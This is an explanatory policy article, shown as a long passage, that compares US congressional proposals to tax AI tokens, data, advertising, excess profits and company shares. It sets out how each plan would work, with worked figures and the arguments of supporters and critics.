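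Anthropic has been more cautious since. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) said that taxes on tokens or computing power "deserve serious study" but did not adopt them as company policy. It drew on the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think a token tax could suit an economy where people still do most of the consuming. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's output, they argue, a tax on computing hardware might work better.

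In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan with three levels of response to unemployment. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for measures such as training grants and wage insurance if unemployment reaches around 5 percent, and larger unemployment benefits at around 10 percent. It adds new sources of tax revenue only at the third level, when unemployment is higher than ever before. In an essay with the same title, Amodei mentions taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax as ways to pay for long-term income support, but he gives no rate for either.

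Casar would start at 3 percent now and raise the rate once unemployment passed 5 percent. One argument for starting now is that the tax would take effect a year after enactment under his bill, so if Congress waited for record unemployment, the revenue would arrive long after people needed help. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, would also begin early. His *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes a surcharge of, for example, 10 percent, with the revenue set aside for displaced workers until their needs are clearer. The drawback of starting early is that every AI user would pay for job losses that researchers have not yet found in the economy as a whole.

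### Which uses should pay

Oren Etzioni's comparison of tokens with keystrokes is partly an objection to counting tokens, which a tax on their price addresses. But his deeper objection still applies. He told ABC News that a token tax "measures effort, not displacement of workers," as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*. If AI suppliers passed on the tax in Casar's bill, a drug company that spends $1 million on AI to search for new compounds would bear the same $30,000 as an insurer that spends $1 million on AI to replace its claims department.

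The robot tax that Etzioni accepts would spare the drug company, but someone would have to determine which firms had replaced workers. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer new associates without dismissing any. AI sales are much easier to tax, though they are only loosely related to job losses.

At 3 percent, taxing the wrong firm does little harm, because a drug company won't abandon a promising line of research over a $30,000 tax. But the low rate also means the tax does little to protect jobs. Casar's office says it would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job, by which Casar means the payroll tax they no longer pay. On a $50,000 salary, the employer's half of that tax is $3,825. If an AI service costing $5,000 a year replaces the worker, Casar's tax is $150. Weinberg says his 10 percent rate roughly matches employers'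 payroll taxes, but it would come to $500 because he applies it to the price of the AI, not the wage it replaces.

A much higher rate would protect more jobs but also discourage more of the uses Etzioni wants to keep. Casar's bill would raise the rate when unemployment was high.

### Models on a firm's own computers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A firm that does this buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. The bill would instead tax the firm itself, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Someone would then have to decide what the firm used the model for, which a token tax was supposed to make unnecessary. An insurer that rents a closed model would owe the tax however it used the model, while an insurer running an open model could say that it was only helping its staff.

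Suppose the insurer processes 100 billion tokens a year. At $10 per million, a closed model would cost $1 million, and the tax would be $30,000. If outside companies charged 50 cents per million to run an open model, the same tokens would have a market value of $50,000. With no sale, only the 2 percent measure would apply, and the insurer would owe $1,000. To collect that $1,000, the Internal Revenue Service would have to learn that the model existed, check the insurer's own count of its tokens and decide whether the model had cut workforce costs.

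The tax would be only a minor reason to switch, though. If the open model did the job equally well, the insurer would save $950,000 by moving to it, and the lower tax would add only $29,000 to that. The bigger danger for the program is that firms move to cheap open models for ordinary commercial reasons, which would remove much of the tax base.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) support token taxes and propose audits in stages. Officials would first check token reports from outside the system, then apply standard tax rates, and finally inspect the system itself. This seems more practical for a handful of large AI companies than for thousands of insurers, hospitals and law firms. Irwin and colleagues also consider taxing the amount of computation, which is close to what Casar suggested in the spring. That would avoid disputes over tokens, but a firm running its own machines would still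 have to report honestly how it used them.

### Use abroad

Etzioni also asks what happens if the United States taxes American tokens and customers turn to Chinese models. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, argued more broadly in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if Congress taxes AI, development will slow down or go "elsewhere."

Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax at the point of sale, based on where people use the AI rather than where the servers are. A Chinese company selling to an insurer in Ohio would then owe the same tax as an American company, and moving a data center to Canada would not reduce the tax. European countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way, and when a foreign seller doesn't collect it from a business customer, the customer generally has to account for it. A tax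 on American use would also leave American companies' sales abroad untaxed, so it would not put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors there.

Some AI use would still escape the tax. A multinational could have a subsidiary in another country buy the AI and process its American claims there, much as companies already move profits abroad. Avoiding a 3 percent tax is a small reward for that trouble, but the reward would grow if unemployment pushed up the rate.

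Casar answers that he is not interested in a "race to the bottom" with China, and that slower adoption by big companies is "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers time to adapt. The second point holds only if companies delay using AI. If they buy it from someone who doesn't pay the tax, the layoffs happen on the same schedule and the jobs program gets no money.

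## Mark Kelly's three taxes and the AI Horizon Fund

Casar would tax only the use of AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and possible presidential candidate in 2028, would also tax AI companies' profits and the advertising revenue of large internet companies. He announced his bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, in a Senate speech on 22 September 2026, saying the country couldn't expect companies to help "out of the goodness of their hearts," and introduced it two days later.

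Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) says the taxes would apply to the largest technology companies. It describes what each one would tax but gives no rates or size thresholds.

| Tax | What it would fall on | Would a loss-making company owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | Revenue from online ads | Yes |
| AI use | Amount of data that AI generates | Yes |
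| Excess profits | AI firms' profits above a normal level | No |

The last column matters because, as Ramzanali points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, partly because they supply AI's infrastructure or put AI into products people already use. An excess-profits tax alone would therefore miss the best-known AI developers for now.

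### Ten kilobytes of AI

Kelly's tax on AI use is based on the amount of data, not the number of tokens. Tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) notes that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is about 1,700 words of plain English text.

A company can't change the size of a byte the way it can with a token, but bytes are a poor measure of computation. A model may work for an hour on a hard engineering problem and return half a page, while a simple program can fill a disk in seconds. Bytes are an even poorer measure of the human work that AI replaces, as the rough file sizes in the next table show.

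| What the AI produces | Size | Taxable units |
|---|---|---|
| A legal memo of 1,700 words | 10 kilobytes | 1 |
| A detailed picture | 2 megabytes | 200 |
| A million insurance decisions of 10 bytes each | 10 megabytes | 1,000 |
| A one-minute video | 50 megabytes | 5,000 |

The insurer would owe a fifth as much tax as someone who made a single short video, even if it had replaced a whole claims department. Saving the video in a more compressed format could halve the tax on it.

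This example assumes that the tax counts only the model's output, as Roll Call describes it. If the tax also counted input, and each insurance claim included a 50-kilobyte file, the million decisions would total about five million units. The insurer would then owe a thousand times as much as the video maker. A small change in the definition would therefore determine which industry paid most of the tax. Leahey argues in a Bloomberg Tax column that the bill does not link the technology well to economic harm, and the 10-kilobyte unit supports that criticism.

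### When a profit counts as excessive

An excess-profits tax applies only to the profit a company earns above a normal level. Governments have generally defined "normal" as either the company's average profit in earlier years or a fixed return on the money invested in the business. During the Second World War, American companies could choose between the two definitions.

Meta's results show how the first method works. The company's net profit averaged about $23 billion a year from 2018 to 2020. The table applies an illustrative tax rate of 20 percent to any profit above that average.

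| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $118 billion | $117 billion |
| Net profit | $39 billion | $23 billion |
| Normal profit | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| Excess profit | $16 billion | $0 |
| Tax at 20% | $3.2 billion | $0 |

Meta's revenue barely changed in 2022, but its costs rose sharply and its excess profit disappeared. A 5 percent tax on revenue would have raised about $5.9 billion in both 2021 and 2022.

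Past profits are a less useful guide to what counts as normal profit for a young company. Suppose an AI developer has invested $100 billion, has lost money every year and then earns $10 billion. If the law compares that profit with past profits, the whole $10 billion is excess, and a 20 percent tax would take $2 billion. If the law instead treats an 8 percent return on invested capital as normal, the first $8 billion is exempt and the tax falls to $400 million, a bigger difference than most changes to the rate would make.

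The law also has to specify which measure of profit it taxes. Because of expensing, a company that is building data centers can have a taxable profit far below the profit it reports to shareholders. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet, against a statutory rate of 21 percent, though expensing is only one reason for the gap. An excess-profits tax based on taxable profit would raise least from the companies building fastest. Basing it on reported profit would avoid much of this problem, because companies spread equipment costs over several years in their reports to shareholders.

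The case for taxing excess profits is that the tax takes most from the companies that have gained most and spares products that barely break even. A company that keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit still has a reason to earn it. In discussing data centers, Andrew Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a Washington group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, say that "taxing resulting profits" captures the gains from AI better than denying companies their write-offs, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. That supports taxing profits, though the ordinary corporate income tax already does so without singling out an industry.

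Investors could still put less money into AI, because the tax takes part of the gains from successful investments and doesn't refund losses on failed ones. If investors put $1 billion into each of ten startups, and nine fail while one returns $12 billion, they make $2 billion. A 20 percent tax on the winner's $11 billion gain takes $2.2 billion, leaving them with a $200 million loss. A large company that ran all ten projects itself could subtract the nine failures first and would owe at most $400 million. The tax would therefore discourage investment in startups more than in large companies, unless the size threshold exempted a startup even after it succeeded.

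### Why tax advertising?

The advertising tax is the hardest of the three to connect with lost jobs. Google and Facebook earned enormous sums from ads long before chatbots appeared, and a company's ad revenue doesn't measure how many people its software has replaced.

Kelly ties advertising to AI on the grounds that AI helps to sell the ads. He first proposed the Horizon Fund in *AI for America*, a roadmap published in September 2025. *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* listed profits from AI-powered advertising tools and windfalls in AI revenue among the possible sources of money. In the roadmap, Kelly calls it common sense to draw on the "enormous profits of the big companies developing and deploying AI." Ad sellers deploy AI when they use it to decide who sees which ad.

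But the bill would tax advertising revenue as a whole, and AI accounts for only part of that. Suppose AI tools raise a company's annual ad sales from $100 billion to $110 billion. A 5 percent tax on the total comes to $5.5 billion, but the company would have owed $5 billion of that without AI. Kelly's earlier idea of taxing the profits from the AI tools fit his argument better, but someone would have had to work out how much of each sale was due to AI.

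The better argument for the tax is practical. Ad revenue is large and easy to audit, and it comes in whether or not selling AI is profitable yet. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that supports higher taxes on corporations, projects in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* that digital advertising will reach about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2030. In today's economy that would be nearly $500 billion a year, so each percentage point of tax could raise up to $5 billion. Kelly's tax would raise less than that because it would exempt smaller sellers.

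Other lawmakers also want to tax ad revenue. BillTrack50's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) describes a House bill that would impose a 50 percent tax on digital advertising services at companies with more than $2.5 billion in US ad receipts. The proceeds would be divided among three trust funds, including one for local journalism. The bill has no connection to AI or job losses, which suggests that lawmakers find ad revenue attractive for largely unrelated reasons.

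Kelly's supporters also say that the technology industry would pay. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, makes this point in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). This is only partly true of an advertising tax. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to ads shown there. If it did the same in the United States, a restaurant in Phoenix that advertised on Google would pay part of Kelly's tax, although the bill is also meant to support small businesses. A tax on excess profits is harder to pass on, because a company that has already chosen its most profitable price gains nothing by raising it.

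### What the fund would pay for

Revenue from all three taxes would go into the AI Horizon Fund, which Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes as a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Congress would lend the fund $30 billion at the start, which would let programs begin before the taxes brought in much money. The fund would repay the Treasury over time. For example, if the taxes raised $10 billion a year and the programs cost $8 billion, repayment would take 15 years even without interest.

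A council of AI experts, with members from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomes this as "bringing labor and workers to the table." Unions and universities run training programs, so the council would need strict rules on grants to its members' own organizations.

One program would pay people to start careers in work that depends on "human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication, and relationship-based work." The jobs could include nursing aide and teaching assistant. Such jobs overlap with the ones Gates wants to reserve for humans, but Kelly would not forbid machines to do them. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, says the bill would greatly expand national service. He thinks this could offer experience and a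 chance to develop judgment to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out.

This program matters for young people because unemployment benefits mostly don't reach them. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim them, and the damage researchers have found so far is concentrated among workers in their early twenties. The fund would also support entrepreneurs and small businesses, which might suit someone whose occupation has disappeared but who has the skills and contacts to work independently.

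Kelly would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's earlier wages for 26 weeks. State programs typically replace about half, up to a weekly maximum, and some stop much sooner. Florida has for decades paid no more than $275 a week, and benefits there end after 12 weeks when unemployment is low. A Florida worker who used to earn $1,000 a week could collect $3,300 in total under those rules and $19,500 under Kelly's minimum.

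Higher benefits let people look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one available. They also weaken the incentive to return to work quickly, though the 26-week limit reduces this effect. The limit also makes the benefit a poor fit for people whose occupation is disappearing, since training for a new one can easily take more than half a year.

The uses that Roll Call lists don't include pensions. The bill's effect on Social Security would be indirect and small. Wages from the new career programs would generate payroll tax. But unemployment benefits don't count as wages, so nobody pays payroll tax on them and they don't add to a worker's future pension.

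### Depending on high profits

Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and had received no figure when it published its report on 25 September. No one can calculate the revenue without tax rates, but a rough estimate of the spending is possible. If two million people are drawing unemployment benefits at any time, close to the level of recent years, and Kelly's minimum gives each an extra $250 a week, the increase alone would cost $26 billion a year. The starting money would then last a little over a year. An advertising tax would need a rate of more than 5 percent to cover the increase each year.

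In a bad recession the costs could triple, judging by 2009, when about six million people were drawing regular state benefits. Tax revenue could fall at the same time, because companies cut their advertising when sales fall and excess profits can vanish, as Meta's did in 2022 without a recession. Casar's bill at least raises its tax rates when unemployment goes up. Roll Call notes that Kelly's plan, like Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public stake in AI companies, depends on technology companies earning high profits.

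How serious this is depends on why people lose their jobs. If AI companies become very profitable by selling software that replaces workers, revenue from the excess-profits tax will rise along with unemployment, and the fund will have the most money when displaced workers need it. If AI instead disappoints investors and the boom collapses, construction workers and programmers will lose their jobs while the companies have no excess profits to tax. The fund would work much better in the first case, which is the one Kelly has in mind.

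Kelly's roadmap proposed several sources of revenue for the fund, which would give it some protection if one of them shrank. The tax on AI use would keep bringing in money even if profits fell, as long as people kept using the models. The other two taxes are less independent than they appear, because Alphabet and Meta would probably pay much of both, and a fall in advertising would also reduce their profits. A larger reserve saved in good years would protect the fund better, but the fund would have to build it while repaying the Treasury.

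### Supporters, critics and co-sponsors

Sean O'Brien, general president of the Teamsters, and Weingarten's teachers' union back the bill. Several former officials also praise it, including former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Erika McEntarfer, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, says the companies bringing in AI should pay to repair the harm it causes. Most of the statements Kelly's office collected focus on training, benefits and a voice for workers, which the bill's supporters can agree on without settling how to measure excess profit. Sperling, by contrast, discusses the revenue proposals and calls them "admirably detailed." He says they make those who profit from AI-related displacement help pay for it, but a tax on all online advertising does not do that.

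Much of the opposition dates from before the bill, when Kelly had only a roadmap. Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy* names him among the advocates of AI taxes and argues that AI's economic effects could vary so widely that tailoring tax policy to them would be a mistake. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel criticize the wider debate, saying lawmakers have gone straight to "which tax?" without first deciding what they want to achieve. Kelly's bill is open to this criticism because its taxes on ads, data and profits would each make sense for a different purpose. The advertising tax may be enough if the aim is only to raise money from big technology companies, while the excess-profits tax fits best if the aim is to share the gains from AI.

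In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, the Arizona columnist Robert Robb is more sympathetic to Kelly's spending than to the rest of his plan. He objects most to the part of the roadmap that would have companies consult workers and unions before adopting AI, because he expects the largest gains to come from ordinary businesses using it. But he accepts that a more extensive safety net could be appropriate if AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

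Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it, and like Casar's, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. The Constitution requires tax bills to begin in the House, so even with a Senate majority, Kelly's taxes would have to pass as part of a bill that started there.

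## Bernie Sanders's public stake in AI companies

Kelly's fund would depend on AI companies paying tax year after year. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, would instead make the public a part owner of the companies. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would take half of each large AI company's stock as a one-time tax. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that spends its returns on the public or pays them out. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since the bill went to the Senate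 Finance Committee.

### From a robot tax to shares

Sanders had earlier backed a robot tax. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the ranking member, reported that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT how far machines could replace people in each occupation, so it is weak evidence. Their report called for a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers hurt by AI.

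A robot tax is charged to the company that uses the machine, while the 2026 bill would give the public half of the company that supplies it. Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims workers earning $50,000 each with an AI service that costs $5 million a year, and the supplier makes $1 million of profit on the sale. Under Gates's levy, which would match the payroll taxes on the workers' wages, the insurer would owe $7.65 million a year. The public's half of the supplier's profit would be $500,000. Most of the gain from replacing the workers would go to the insurer, and a stake in the supplier would give the public none of it.

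With a public stake, nobody has to count units of labor or prove that the insurer replaced anyone. But the stake doesn't change the price of AI, so it gives the insurer no reason to keep its staff. Sanders would instead use the government's votes to slow automation. He told reporters that the fund's overseers could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

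### Which companies and which shares

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Because the threshold is based on sales, a company above it would owe the tax even if it lost money. The receipts can come from data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that GPT-4 was among the first to pass in 2023.

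Sanders describes these as the largest AI companies, but the definition is much broader. It could include a maker of network switches for AI data centers or a manufacturer of self-steering tractors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the large number of such companies first among the bill's practical problems.

A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI part would owe the tax. Amazon, for instance, would have to split its cloud computing from its online store. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982. The bill also forbids any entity in another line of business to hold an AI company. Taken literally, this ban could exclude pension funds, though Sanders presumably means it to apply only to controlling owners.

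The government would receive newly issued shares rather than take shares from existing owners. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. An investor with ten shares would still have ten, but their stake would fall from 10 percent of the company to 5 percent.

The company would have to match each class of shares separately, which matters when founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder has 20 special shares with ten votes each. The founder controls 200 of the 300 votes, or 67 percent. After the tax, the Treasury has 300 of 600 votes, and the founder's 200 votes are 33 percent of the total.

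### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. At most four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in a covered company. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the House speaker would submit all the lists of candidates. Sanders's summary describes these lists as bipartisan, but they would all come from one party's leaders whenever that party controlled both chambers.

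In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises the government equal representation on each company's board. The bill could give it more, because the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. In a contested election, the candidates with the most votes win, and many small investors don't vote. If the government votes all 100 of its shares and private investors vote 80 of their 100, the government casts 56 percent of the votes and could fill every seat.

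Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Profit is not among these goals, and other shareholders could not sue the directors for putting the goals ahead of it.

### What each person would receive

The tax would take half of a company's shares whatever their price, so collecting it would not require an estimate of the company's worth, which is one of the hardest problems in taxing wealth. The Treasury would need valuations only to calculate the payout. It would use market prices for listed companies, and a recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method for private ones. It would then average the fund's month-end values, and Congress could spend 5 percent of that average each year, minus the fund's running costs.

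The next table applies the 5 percent payout to one company worth $1 trillion and to the whole $7 trillion fund, assuming 340 million residents and ignoring running costs. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth around $1 trillion when they go public.

| Share prices | Public half of one company | Yearly payment per person from it | Whole fund | Yearly payment per person from the fund |
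|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $500 billion | $74 | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| Up 50% | $750 billion | $110 | $10.5 trillion | $1,544 |
| Down 50% | $250 billion | $37 | $3.5 trillion | $515 |
| Down 80% | $100 billion | $15 | $1.4 trillion | $206 |

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no invested money to lose. But the public would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and a family of four that had come to rely on $4,100 a year could get only $2,100.

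These figures also assume the fund has cash to pay out. Suppose AI shares return 8 percent a year, with 7.5 points from higher share prices and 0.5 from dividends. The $7 trillion fund would gain $560 billion, but only $35 billion of that would be cash, or $103 per person. Sanders told reporters that the payouts would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable yet. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Mueller that he doesn't expect "dividends in any normal sense" from AI companies for a very long time.

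Paying the full $350 billion from dividends would cost the companies $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive an equal amount. That total is more than the nearly $600 billion that companies are expected to invest in AI in the United States this year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

The fund could raise the missing cash by selling about 4.5 percent of its shares each year. At an 8 percent return, its value would still grow, but after ten years the public would own about 32 percent of each company instead of 50. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The bill states only that no payout shall require a sale, so it might still allow sales.

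The bill would let Congress decide how to divide the money between direct payments and public services. It lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as possible uses. Payments of $1,000 per person would use almost all of the 5 percent. If Congress spent half of the 5 percent on services, they would receive $175 billion and each person would get about $515. Retirees would receive the same payment as everyone else, and the bill assigns no money to the Social Security trust funds.

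### Is it a tax or a seizure?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason (2026), calls the plan an obvious confiscation and argues that letting owners keep the other half makes no difference. The post appeared before Sanders published the bill. His final version is an excise tax that leaves every existing share with its owner, which may help in court because judges have long treated taxes differently from takings. But an investor whose $10 billion stake falls to $5 billion loses as much as one who has to hand over half the shares.

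The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. A state with 12 percent of the population would have to supply 12 percent of the revenue, even if most of the companies were there. Glogower (2024) writes in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* that dividing a tax this way is impracticable or impossible today, and that the requirement could stop Congress from taxing wealth. Excises are exempt. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, but a company would owe half its stock no matter how far its AI work exceeded the threshold. A court could therefore decide that the tax is on property.

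Congress might be able to reduce that risk. Brooks and Gamage argue in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* that lawmakers can draft a wealth tax to allow for uncertainty about how the Supreme Court would rule. Careful drafting would not settle whether the government must pay for the shares. If the courts required it to, the cost would be about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

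Many of the people who would lose half their stake are ordinary savers. Eight large technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500 stock index, according to the Congressional Research Service. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index has about $40,000 in those companies. If AI accounted for half of the companies' value, the tax would cost this saver $10,000, or about ten years of payments. People with no shares would gain from the first check. The bottom half of Americans own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, Patterson and Mallaby note in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, so most people would probably come out ahead if the payments arrived as planned.

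### The effect on investment

Past investment can't be undone, so economists often say that a tax on existing wealth does little harm to investment if everyone believes the government will never repeat it. Sanders's tax would apply only once to each company, but it would also apply to every future company whose AI sales passed $200 million. A startup would owe nothing just below that threshold and half its stock just above it, and investors would take that into account before the company was founded.

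The bill would also make it expensive to raise money later, because a company would owe the government one new share for each share it sold. Suppose private investors and the government each own half of a company worth $100 billion, and it sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data center. After the sale, the company is worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of that, the government owns $55 billion, and the earlier private owners have $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The same rule would apply to shares given to employees as part of their pay.

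Borrowing would not trigger the tax, so companies would have a strong reason to take on debt instead. The added debt would make them more likely to fail in a downturn, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue them.

Critics interviewed by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would still treat a relocated company as American if its old shareholders kept most of the stock or if its management and significant business stayed in the United States. That would deter companies from moving only on paper, but the government would find it much harder to make a company founded in Toronto issue half its shares to the US Treasury.

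### The state as owner and regulator

The federal government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. If delaying a dangerous model cut $100 billion from its developer's value, the fund would lose $50 billion. Even Sanders's separate bill to ban superintelligence would probably reduce the fund's value.

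Sanders answers that the public needs the power "to stand up and say no," and the commission's duties put safety and workers ahead of profit. That is better protection than an ordinary government shareholding would have. That protection would weaken if voters came to expect their checks, because a commissioner who stopped a profitable product would be cutting everyone's income.

Owning half of every competitor would also give the government a reason to discourage competition, because a price war between two AI companies helps their customers but hurts an investor who owns half of both. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum, which generally opposes government intervention in markets, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the government's directors have the same goals.

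### Alaska's oil fund

Sanders's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state established 50 years ago with oil revenue. It pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Alaska fund has more than $89 billion. That is about $120,000 per resident, compared with about $21,000 per American in the fund Sanders proposes. A 5 percent payout from the Alaska fund comes to about $6,000 per resident, so the state can pay a $1,000 dividend and still spend several times as much on public services.

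Alaska's fund also invests its oil money around the world instead of keeping it all in oil stocks, while Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies.

DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations that millions of people created. That is a reasonable basis for some public claim on the companies that built the models, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half, and it is much weaker for a company that makes network switches. Reason (2026) adds that Sanders opposes the oil and gas drilling that pays for both funds, but this doesn't affect whether a similar fund would work for AI.

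### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

Sanders cites the AI companies in support of his bill, and they have proposed milder versions of it. In a 13-page paper published in April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI also supported robot taxes in the paper, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Anthropic has raised the idea of sovereign wealth funds and of "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," which would give people investments before AI affected their incomes, with priority for those in the jobs most exposed to AI.

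In early July, OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company, and it wanted other developers to do the same, according to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $7 annually.

Some investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Mallaby suspects a commercial motive, since government backing could bring contracts to OpenAI and reassure buyers of its shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren fears taxpayers could end up rescuing the company, and Quartz reports that she wants the Treasury and commerce secretaries to testify about the idea.

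President Trump also favors public stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said on 5 June, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. But the stakes he has discussed would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers equity to cash payouts.

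Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Mueller reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax act created, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI's $50 billion would give each of about 73 million children a single deposit of roughly $685. Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but officials dropped the broader idea that year over concerns about the national debt.

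The administration's precedent is its August 2025 deal with Intel, which converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, into 9.9 percent of the chipmaker at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, though households have received nothing from that gain. Stakes in AI developers would be far more expensive. Five percent of one company worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as the CHIPS Act's entire $52 billion fund, so the administration would need the companies to donate shares. Axios expects that even a donation would probably require an act of Congress. The White House had published no details of its plans by July, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had already reacted coldly to the idea.

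## Elizabeth Warren's and Ron Wyden's taxes on data centers

Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have each proposed taxing the data centers that run AI. Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, proposed in May 2026 to tax them on the electricity they use. Wyden, an Oregon senator and the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would take a percentage of their revenue. He released a draft of his tax on 23 October, along with a plan for longer unemployment benefits that Warren co-sponsors.

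### Warren's three taxes

In *Warren for TIME*, Warren (2026) calls for "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers." She wants it to fall on companies that can afford it, with bigger data centers paying more. She gives no rate or revenue estimate.

Warren also proposes two larger taxes. One is a wealth tax, because AI founders can become billionaires through shares they never sell and so owe no income tax on the gain. The article has no rate for this either, but the bill Warren introduced in 2021 would have charged 2 percent a year on net worth above $50 million and 3 percent on anything above $1 billion. A founder with $10 billion in unsold shares would have owed $289 million a year. A wealth tax would face the same constitutional doubts about taxing property as Sanders's share tax. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January that extreme inequality could justify heavier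 taxes, and warned billionaires that if they resisted a good version of such taxes they would get "a bad version designed by a mob," Roll Call reports.

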